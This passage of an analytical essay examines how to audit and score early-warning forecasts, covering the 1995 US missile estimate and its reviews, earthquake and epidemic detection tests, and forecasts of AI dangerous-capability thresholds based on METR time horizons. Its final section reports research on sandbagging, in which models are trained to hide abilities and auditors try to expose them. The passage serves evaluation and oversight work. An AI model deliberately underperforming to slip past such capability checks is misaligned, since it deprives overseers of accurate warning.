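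The auditors didn't assess the missile threat itself, and couldn't have done so properly because the director of central intelligence refused them interviews and supporting documents. He argued that only the congressional intelligence committees had the right to oversee such work. Although the auditors could show that the analysts hadn't justified their confidence in writing, they had no way to find out whether the analysts had better evidence in their files.

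### What a panel with access to the files found

Congress also ordered a review from outside government. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, chose a predecessor, Robert Gates, to lead a panel with six other experts in defence and foreign policy. The panel's unclassified report, released as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), is in some ways harsher than GAO's. It found no political interference, but called the estimate rushed and "politically naive". It considered the decision not to give Alaska and Hawaii fuller attention "foolish from every possible perspective".

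The panel also found that the analysts had treated weapons inconsistently. They dismissed the threat from intercontinental missiles because hostile countries lacked the technology, so they hardly considered what those countries wanted. They accepted that a country could fire shorter-range cruise missiles from a ship, but dismissed that threat because they saw no good reason for anyone to try it. Nobody had asked what would happen if an enemy did something the agencies didn't expect. In his testimony, *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1996), Gates called for a "red team" of inventive people from outside the agencies to look for faster routes to a missile threat.

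Despite all this, the panel thought the main conclusion was sound and the case for it "even stronger than presented". The analysts had left out a good deal of technical evidence that was in the supporting material. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles, and India more than 15 to develop a space rocket. A country that bought all the parts would still have to make them work together and test the missile in flight, where others could see it.

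The panel also thought the analysts should have listed the signs they would look for and the minimum time from each sign to a working missile. With such a list, readers could have checked the promise of warning year by year instead of waiting until 2010.

According to Cerniello's *Panel Upholds NIE Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S*, Republican congressman Curt Weldon complained that the panel had never heard from the members of Congress who alleged political pressure. His complaint concerned only that allegation and didn't affect the technical case.

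### "Little or no warning"

Congress asked a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to assess the missile threat itself. In the *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998), its nine members concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. If a country bought a complete missile or launched a shorter-range one from a ship, the United States might have "little or no warning".

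This changed the calculation for missile defence. If "several" years means three, the lead time falls from five years to two. The response still takes three years, so usable warning falls from two years to minus one.

The commission and the Gates panel disagreed mainly about whether the past was a good guide. The panel expected North Korea to need many years and many flight tests, as larger and richer countries had. The commission called the history of the American and Soviet programmes "irrelevant", because the new missile powers could buy technology and didn't need high standards of accuracy or safety. It pointed out that North Korea had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile after what seemed to be a single successful test. The commission also looked at what went into each programme, such as foreign parts and experts, instead of waiting for visible results. It found that assessments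 based only on what analysts knew for certain had lagged two to eight years behind the real programmes.

The commission had unusually wide access. Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee (1998) that the commission's members had attended 200 briefings and could see secret material from many separate programmes, while an ordinary analyst could see only material for his own area. The Rumsfeld Commission (1999) later described a two-hour briefing after which a manager told the members that most of what they had heard was wrong. The briefers were sincere but weren't cleared to see the information that contradicted them.

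The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, rejected the alarm. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote in a letter of 24 August 1998 that they "remain confident" of getting the necessary warning of a hostile country's "indigenous" intercontinental missile. They thought a country was unlikely to acquire one quickly and undetected with foreign help. Rumsfeld replied that no purely indigenous programmes existed, because all these countries were trading technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* (1999) prints both sides, along with a speech by Robert Walpole, the intelligence official responsible for the subject. Walpole promised five years' warning unless a country bought a missile, a space rocket or a whole factory, or already had a space rocket of its own, so the disagreement was partly about how likely these exceptions were.

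A week after Shelton's letter, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong 1 rocket over Japan. US intelligence had expected a launch, but not the third stage or the satellite on top. The third stage failed and the rocket was not a usable intercontinental missile, but the launch showed that North Korea could separate rocket stages in flight, which many experts had doubted.

The surprise helped the commission win the argument in Washington. In the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the agencies began dating a new threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, because a country might use a missile as a threat after one successful test. They acknowledged that this change alone brought their projected dates forward by a few years. In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, Thielmann (2003) objected that it made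 the threat look closer when the missiles hadn't changed. He had until recently run the State Department office that analysed weapons proliferation, which had been less alarmed than the other agencies. Anyone comparing the 1995 and 1999 estimates would have to correct for the change in dating.

### How the predictions turned out

North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nearly seven years after NIE 95-19's 15 years ran out.

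| Source | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 1995 | No new country will have a missile able to reach the 48 states by November 2010 | Correct, as far as anyone knows |
| Gates panel, 1996 | A home-grown intercontinental missile threat from a developing country is unlikely before 2010 | Correct |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | North Korea or Iran could have such a missile about five years after deciding to build it | North Korea's first test came 19 years after the report; the date of its decision is unknown |
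| Joint Chiefs, 1998 | A quick, undetected acquisition with foreign help is unlikely | None had occurred by 2010 |
| National Intelligence Council, 1999 | North Korea will probably test the larger Taepo Dong 2 in 1999, unless politics delays it | First test in 2006, which failed |

The estimate that GAO had faulted for its reasoning turned out to be right, but this doesn't mean that GAO was wrong. One correct prediction can't distinguish justified certainty from good luck. If there was really a 20% chance that a new country would get such a missile by 2010, a forecaster who said it was impossible would still have had an 80% chance of being right. This is why researchers who score intelligence forecasts statistically need many of them.

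The Rumsfeld Commission's central claim is harder to score because its five years began with a decision that nobody outside the country could observe. If no missile appeared, the country might not have decided yet. Rumsfeld told the Senate that North Korea could have made its decision four years earlier, which would have put the missile a year away. He and his colleagues also described both North Korea and Iran as already pursuing missiles that could threaten US territory. Most readers would have concluded that the five years had begun. Thielmann found that by 2003 none of the new missile powers had flown a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could work, or both.

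The commission has a partial defence. North Korea suspended its long-range flight tests in 1999 during negotiations with the United States and didn't resume them until 2006, so diplomacy may have delayed the danger. The commission was also right that a programme could speed up unexpectedly. In July 2017 *The Washington Post* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had moved its forecast for a reliable North Korean intercontinental missile from 2020 to 2018. US officials had known for two decades that North Korea wanted such a missile, but a warning that general didn't tell them when to have defences ready, and they misjudged how fast the programme would move in its last few years.

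### Who the reviewers were and what they could test

| Reviewer | Who chose the members | What they could see | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranat Commission | The chief justice, after a cabinet decision | Secret records and 58 witnesses | Decisions before and at the start of a past war |
| Israeli military, 2025 | The military itself | Its own records and staff | Its own conduct, but not the government's |
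| GAO | GAO, at the request of a committee chairman | Three secret estimates, but no interviews or supporting files | Whether the text met five standards |
| Gates panel | The director of central intelligence, on Congress's orders | The estimate, its supporting material and briefings | Political pressure, method and the strength of the evidence |
| Rumsfeld Commission | Party leaders in Congress nominated them; the director appointed them | Secret material from across the agencies | The missile threat itself |

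All three American reviews reached conclusions that suited the people who had set up the reviews. An advocate of missile defence requested GAO's audit, which undermined the estimate he disliked. The head of the intelligence agencies picked the Gates panel, which upheld the agencies' conclusion. The Republican majority in Congress named six of the Rumsfeld Commission's nine members, according to Thielmann, and the commission's findings strengthened the case for the missile defence that the party wanted. This pattern doesn't prove bias. Both the panel and the commission were unanimous, and the commission included people who disagreed about missile defence.

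The Israeli inquiries had a related weakness. The Agranat Commission recommended dismissing the chief of staff and several intelligence officers, but declined to judge the ministers' responsibility to parliament. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1974) predicted that critics would accuse the commission of ignoring political responsibility and scapegoating the military. In 2025 the Israeli military could investigate only itself, and a panel of retired officers later judged several of its inquiries inadequate.

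Access to more secret material didn't guarantee a better forecast. The Rumsfeld Commission probably saw more of it than the Gates panel, yet the panel came closer on timing. The commission deliberately asked what a country could do, and its members told the Senate that they hadn't estimated how likely each possibility was. That approach is useful for finding gaps in a defence, but readers were wrong to treat the list of possibilities as a timetable.

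### Auditing an AI warning claim

Anyone can apply GAO's five standards to an AI company's published safety policy or risk report, without access to the company. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy would fail the first standard because it doesn't quantify its confidence that its tests will give enough warning. Anthropic would do better on the last because it is open about what it can't yet specify. Such an audit can show that a company hasn't supported its claim, but not that its tests would miss a dangerous model, because the company may have better evidence that it hasn't published, as the missile analysts did.

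An auditor with inside access to an AI company, as METR has had at some, should not rely on a single team's account. The testing team may sincerely report that a model is far from a threshold because nobody has told the team about a stronger internal model, or about another team's better way of drawing out the model's abilities. The auditor needs to speak to other teams and see the raw results.

The exceptions to a claim need as much attention as the claim itself. US intelligence could offer five years' warning of a home-grown missile, but not of a purchased one. Similarly, a company might give months of warning when an ability grows steadily with training, but none if a new prompting method or software tool suddenly unlocks it. The company should say which routes to the danger its promise covers and how likely it thinks the others are. It should also list the signs it expects to see before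 the danger, with the shortest likely time from each sign to the danger, as the Gates panel recommended for missiles. If a model gains the ability without one of those signs appearing first, the auditor will know the company misunderstood how the danger develops.

Finally, an auditor should ask the company what it would do if a model turned out today, without warning, to have the dangerous ability. The company should produce a written plan, name the people who would carry it out, and show which safeguards already work. Israel's army could not have passed this check in September 1973, and an auditor could have found this out without knowing Egypt's intentions.

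## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored later

The 1995 missile estimate named an event and a date, so anyone could score it in November 2010. In a prospective test like this, nobody can change the prediction or the definition of success afterwards to fit the outcome.

A warning rule can fit past data by luck, even when the researchers are honest. Suppose they try 20 useless rules on old records, and each has a 5% chance of fitting well. If the rules are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one fits well. Google Flu Trends had this problem on a far larger scale. In a prospective test, researchers have to pick their rule before the new data exists, so they can't choose it because it happens to fit that data.

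### How seismologists test each other's forecasts

Researchers launched the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) in California in 2007. Seismologists submit their forecasts to an independent testing centre, usually as software that the centre runs itself. According to *Preface to the Focus Section* (2018), CSEP uses "fixed and standardized statistical tests and authoritative data sets". By then it had four centres around the world and was evaluating more than 400 models and model versions. *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* explains that the scientific community agrees on the criteria in advance.

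A typical forecast divides a region into small cells and gives the number of earthquakes expected in each. One standard score takes the logarithm of the number expected wherever an earthquake strikes, then subtracts the total number expected everywhere. Suppose a region has ten cells and one earthquake occurs, in the first cell:

- A forecast of 0.1 earthquakes in every cell scores ln 0.1 − 1 = −3.3.
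- A forecast of 0.5 in the first cell and 0.5 spread over the others scores ln 0.5 − 1 = −1.7, which is better.
- A forecast of one earthquake in every cell scores ln 1 − 10 = −10.

Of the three forecasters, the third gave the highest forecast for the first cell but scored worst overall, because the score penalises false alarms in the other nine cells.

A five-year test of earthquake forecasts in California, which began in 2006, included 31 earthquakes large enough to count. The best forecast used the locations of past small earthquakes to predict where larger ones would strike. The 31 earthquakes were enough to separate good forecasts from bad ones, but most were moderate, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasts of rare great earthquakes.

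### Why a permanent alarm has no skill

Some forecasters simply declare an alarm or don't. The mathematician George Molchan devised a diagram for scoring such forecasts around 1990. The horizontal axis shows the share of time under alarm, and the vertical axis shows the share of events missed. A good forecaster is near the bottom left corner, with few misses and little time under alarm.

Suppose ten earthquakes strike a region over 100 months, and four people run alarms.

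| Alarm | Time under alarm | Earthquakes missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| On for 20 months picked at random | 20% | 80% on average | 100% |
| On for 20 months picked by a forecaster | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Always on | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An alarm that is on at random for a fifth of the time will catch a fifth of the earthquakes on average. Random alarms lie on a straight line from the top left corner of the diagram to the bottom right. Everywhere on this line, the share of time the alarm is on and the share of earthquakes it misses add up to 100%. The permanent alarm, at one end of the line, misses no earthquakes, but it requires no knowledge of them either.

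The forecaster in the third row caught six of the ten earthquakes. A random alarm would do that well only 0.6% of the time, so the forecaster probably has some skill. If there had been only three earthquakes, catching two would have been weak evidence of skill, because a random alarm would catch at least two 10% of the time. AI has had so few threshold crossings that most alarm records would be similarly weak evidence.

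The straight line is also the wrong comparison if events are more likely at some times than others. Suppose all the dangerous crossings between 2020 and 2026 came in the last two years. An alarm switched on in January 2023 and never switched off would cover 57% of the period and miss no crossings. It would look much better than chance, but only because later models are more capable. Seismologists handle a similar problem with aftershocks by comparing alarms with a simple reference forecast instead of chance. For AI, the reference could be a trend line through earlier models' scores, with each month weighted by the probability of a crossing implied by the trend.

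### The Parkfield prediction

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a town on the San Andreas Fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted in *Science* that the next would come around January 1988, with a 95% chance that it would strike by early 1993. A federal panel of experts endorsed the prediction, and scientists installed instruments throughout the area.

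In October 1992 a smaller earthquake set off the project's highest level of alert, and officials warned the public that a magnitude 6 earthquake might follow within 72 hours. None did, and the period for the main prediction ended a few months later. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. It was about the expected size and broke the expected stretch of fault, but it was more than 11 years late, and the instruments had recorded no clear sign that it was coming.

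The window was so narrow partly because Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the one before, as an early arrival in an otherwise regular series. This made the series look much more predictable. If we use all five gaps as they stand and assume they follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next earthquake runs from about 1967 to 2010. That range includes 2004, but it would have been useless for deciding when to have the instruments and emergency services ready.

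The Parkfield earthquake forecast had a closing date, so everyone could see that it failed. Without that date, its supporters could have called it a success in 2004, when an earthquake of the predicted size struck the predicted place.

### Scoring Canada's intelligence analysts

Intelligence forecasts are usually harder to score because analysts word them vaguely, as GAO found with the missile estimate. But the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had its analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared more than 1,500 of these forecasts, from about six years of reports, with what happened. Alan Barnes had run the division, so he was helping to score his own former staff.

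The study measured two kinds of skill. Calibration is how well the probabilities match the frequencies, so events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. If 30% of the events happen, an analyst who gave every event a 30% chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

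The Canadian analysts did well on both. Their forecasts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. Their main fault was underconfidence, so the probabilities they gave to events they thought likely were too low. Mandel reported in Policy Options that senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and that underconfidence was greater on harder questions. An agency can correct such an error by adjusting the probabilities, but only if it has kept a record of past forecasts.

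The questions may have been easy. For example, a forecast that a stable government will survive the next six months is usually right. The same researchers tested this in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill. They could code only 2,013 of their 3,622 forecasts, so the quality of the other 44% is unknown. A good average also can't show that analysts would catch the one event that matters most, because an agency could score well on 1,500 ordinary forecasts and still miss a war.

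### When would AI models pass the dangerous-capability tests?

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (an AI agent's ability to acquire resources and copy itself), and reasoning about themselves. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when a model would first score highly. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

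The last of those dates is three years away, but there is enough evidence for a provisional score. The hacking capability arrived early in the forecast range, if not before it. In December 2024 the research group Palisade reported that AI agents had solved 95% of one set of hacking challenges on which Phuong and colleagues had reported 29%. Palisade used newer models, better prompts and repeated attempts. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend. For self-replication, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that success on its own tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. That fits the forecast range but doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the tests were different. The forecasts for persuasion and self-reasoning remain unresolved.

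The forecasts can't be given a final score unless someone keeps running the 2024 tests on new models. Google DeepMind has since introduced harder hacking challenges and new tests of stealth and situational awareness. These are probably better tests, but their results can't be used to score forecasts about the old ones.

Forecasters did much worse on biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions by 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters of when AI would reach particular capabilities. One capability was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second capability,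 giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, had probably arrived by then too. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by these forecasts would have been years late.

The same experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. Unlike forecasts of a test result, which can be shown to be wrong, these estimates are almost impossible to score. The chance of no such epidemic over ten years is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish between them.

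Experts have also erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a laboratory trial before it was known. In the trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025.

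| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, top general forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But it shows that the forecasters expected far too many successes. The virologists knew the most about the work, and their forecasts were the furthest from the result, although there were only 17 of them.

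Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. An alarm tied to the virology test would have gone off in April 2025, but the laboratory trial that summer found no measurable help for novices. The alarm might have been false or a useful early warning, depending on how soon AI starts to give novices such help. After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

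### Forecasting from METR's time horizon

Forecasters can also extend a trend in past test results. The best-known trend for AI agents is the time horizon, which METR measures in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
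4. The time at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

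*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the time horizon doubled about every 210 days from 2019 onward, and about every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might jump to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 was far below that, so the trend line did better than the arguments for a sudden jump. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about 10x a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

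These rates give very different predictions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.8 hours. The table shows the horizon each rate implied for a year later.

| Rate of growth | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 31 hours |
| 10x a year | 48 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take people about a working week, or about 40 hours. It also reports that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which equals 10x a year. The recent pace therefore predicted the result well, the long-run pace was far off, and the expected slowdown hadn't appeared yet. Choosing the 10x line now would again be fitting a trend to past data, but the early-2026 post had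 published that rate in advance.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recorded a fuller forecast. In January 2026 she gave a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The next month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March she judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. If 40 hours is right, the outcome so far is at the upper edge of her original range, and her correction was too high. An independent scorer would have waited until 31 December. Scoring early lets a forecaster react to one surprising result, and METR's February estimate was especially uncertain.

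### Why the trend is hard to use as an alarm

METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as Understanding AI reported. We can convert the range into calendar time:

months of progress = doubling time × log₂(upper limit / lower limit).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives 3.6 × log₂(66 / 5.3), or about 13 months. The range for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, also spans about 13 months. A developer that planned to start work on safeguards when a model's horizon reached 20 hours couldn't determine from a single measurement like these whether that point was several months away or several months in the past.

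The noise is worst for the strongest models because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In May 2026 it labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Human completion times for long tasks are also more often estimated than measured. METR calculated in March that correcting for errors in these times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

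The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people took and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas one plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that factor amounts to more than four months of warning. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

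A steady trend in the time horizon needn't mean steady growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treated them as equal would misjudge how fast models were improving.

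The tasks are also tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a horizon inferred from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, at 80% reliability, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, more than 100 times as long as the horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of this gap may have other causes, since Naam inferred the longer figure from a different index and the companies' tasks may include some that no one could complete. A warning based on the benchmark could still come long before a model was equally capable in practice.

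METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. From these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A computer can check in seconds whether code works, but experts have to read a research design to judge it, and they may disagree.

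When models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores level off even if their abilities keep growing, which weakens any warning based on the trend in scores. A developer could mistake the limit of the test for a slowdown. If testers add harder tasks, they have to show that the new scores are comparable with the old ones before extending the trend. If the dangerous ability depends on judgement, progress on checkable software tasks may be well ahead of progress in that ability, or may fall behind it after a new training method is introduced.

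### What a registered AI warning forecast would contain

An AI developer could submit its forecasts to an outside body, as seismologists do with the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Each forecast needs six parts. The example is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Any model the developer trains, including those it uses only internally |
| Test | Version 2 of a named virology test, with set tools, prompts and computing budget |
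| Threshold | A score at least as high as the best of five expert teams |
| Date range | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 70% |
| Scorer | A named outside laboratory that holds the questions and runs the test every month |

The entry also needs a rule for when the test becomes unusable, for example because the questions leak into a model's training data. Without one, the developer could retire a test just before it proves the forecast wrong. The outside body should publish the number of forecasts it holds, even if it keeps their contents secret for a time. Otherwise a company could register 20 forecasts and reveal only the successful ones.

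A simple score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a model passes the threshold in 2027, the developer's 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. A trend line that had given 40% would score 0.36. If no model passes, the developer scores 0.49 and the trend line 0.16. A single result can't show which is the better forecaster, so the developer should also register forecasts for lower thresholds on the same test and for other tests. These would give more results to score, though one sudden jump in ability could decide many of them at once.

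The developer could avoid a recorded crossing by delaying a training run or by giving the scorer a weaker model than its best. The scorer would need access to internal models. It should also record any delay, so that if a developer stops in response to its own forecast, the forecast isn't scored as a false alarm.

To use such forecasts as a warning, the developer has to connect them to its response time. If its safeguards take six months to build, it could register a monthly forecast of the probability that a model will cross the threshold within the next six months, and commit to starting work whenever that probability passes 20%. The scorer could then plot the result on a Molchan diagram, with the share of months above 20% on one axis and the share of crossings that came without six months' notice on the other.

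## Planted signals: testing whether the detector works

Scoring forecasts is slow because it requires waiting for enough threshold crossings. An examiner can instead plant a danger whose size and start date only the examiner knows, then record whether the warning system responds and how long it takes. Twenty-nine timely alerts in a row would support a claim that the system catches nine in ten crossings. Real crossings may take many years to provide that many alerts, but an examiner could plant 30 crossings in one year and would know about every miss.

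### Synthetic outbreaks in real health records

Epidemiologists usually start with real records, such as daily clinic visits, and add the extra patients that an imaginary outbreak would produce. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* notes that the examiner then knows exactly when the outbreak began and how many cases belong to it. It describes one study that inserted 233 week-long outbreaks into an emergency department's records.

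Researchers show the tradeoff between speed and false alarms by trying many alarm thresholds and plotting the average detection delay against the false-alarm rate. The result is an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. A system whose curve lies below another's everywhere is faster, on average, at every false-alarm rate.

The curve depends on how researchers count a detection. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* counts a false alarm before the outbreak starts as a delay of zero days, so a system that went off every day would have a perfect delay score but a very poor false-alarm score. Zheng, Woodall and colleagues (2018), in *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, avoid this by running the system both with and without the planted outbreak. They count a detection only when an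 alarm occurs in the run with the outbreak and not on the same day in the run without it.

In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (2006), Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax spores near Norfolk, Virginia. They modelled how the spores would spread, who would fall ill and when those people would see a doctor, then added these simulated visits to real records. Their alarm system forecast each day's visits and applied the CUSUM method to the forecast errors. They compared this system with ordinary medical diagnosis, in which a blood test first identified anthrax on average 3.7 to 4.1 days after the release.

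| False alarms | Outbreaks the system detected before doctors did | Average head start |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 51–59% | 1.0–1.1 days |
| One every 40 days | 19–28% | About 8 hours |

The ranges cover three sizes of release. At the stricter setting, the system still caught 82–98% of outbreaks, but its detections came an average of 4.3 to 5.1 days after the release, later than the doctors'. Even the one-day head start might be useless in practice, since some health departments routinely wait a day for a second alarm before they act, as Buckeridge and colleagues note.

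### The recordings that new earthquake software must pass

Because seismologists can't plant a real earthquake, they test new warning software by playing recordings of old ones through it as if the data were arriving live. ShakeAlert's testers do this before they recommend any new version for use. In *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*, Cochran, Kohler and colleagues describe a test set of more than 120 events. Besides earthquakes on the West Coast, it includes distant earthquakes, sensor calibrations and faulty signals, some of which had set off false alerts. The testers, who work independently of the programmers, also run the new version on live data alongside the version in service for at least two weeks.

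The software gives slightly different results each time it processes the same recording, so the testers run four to eight copies and average their results. In one replay of 40 earthquakes, it produced good alerts for 28, produced alerts too late to be useful for four, and missed eight.

These replays somewhat overstate the warning time because they leave out the time that data takes to reach the processing centre and alerts take to reach phones. McGuire and colleagues estimate that the two delays typically total about 5 seconds. A 10-second warning in a replay would therefore be about 5 seconds in real life, which is barely enough time to take cover.

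The choice of recordings matters even more. The large earthquakes in ShakeAlert's original test set were recorded on the West Coast before the network had most of its sensors, so the stations that recorded them were widely spaced. Replaying those recordings didn't reveal that the software would lose track of a large earthquake as it grew. The programmers learned this from the Ridgecrest earthquakes of 2019.

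The testers have since looked for weaknesses that no recorded earthquake has exposed. In *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences*, Böse, Andrews and colleagues (2023) combined recordings of earthquakes in pairs, starting one anywhere from a minute before the other to three minutes after it. They found that a smaller earthquake can make the system miss a large one that strikes nearby just afterwards. They proposed adding 25 of their 73 combinations to the standard test.

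Programmers can download the standard recordings and might, even unintentionally, tune the software to pass. Google's re-run of the 2023 Turkish earthquake had the same weakness. The two-week live trial gives some protection against this, but it will rarely include a large earthquake.

### Hidden abilities in AI models

For AI, the examiner trains a model to hold back an ability it is known to have, and a separate team tries to bring the ability out. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The examiner keeps a way to restore the full ability, which proves that the model hasn't lost it.

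*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), the first study of this kind, found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, rewarding good answers also often worked, though less reliably.

The researchers in that study knew the ability was there. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which the testers didn't know which models were hiding anything. One team prepared five models. Two held back an ability and three were harmless, some of which had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the two that were holding back. A referee enforced the rules and judged their evidence.

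The testers first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hiding an ability | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hiding an ability | 93% | 49% |
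| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Under the game's rules, the testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. On the squared-error score from the previous section, where lower is better, they averaged 0.63 without training and 0.45 with it. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% for every model. These scores may exaggerate how wrong the testers were, because winning required at least 90% on every hiding model. Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably overstated their confidence for that reason.

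The testers were much better at recovering abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them. After training on one correct demonstration of a task, Cedar performed slightly better than when the examiners restored its ability. The testers ran out of time to try this on the task where Oak was underperforming, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, although it had been underperforming by only 13. Some harmless models also improved, one of them by 10 points on a science test, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

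For early warning, a developer doesn't always need to know why a model scored low. It can train the model on a demonstration and use the higher of the two scores to judge whether the model has reached an alert threshold. But someone has to supply a correct demonstration, which may be impossible for open-ended research and unwise for a weapon. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't help with Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

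### The elicitation gap in months

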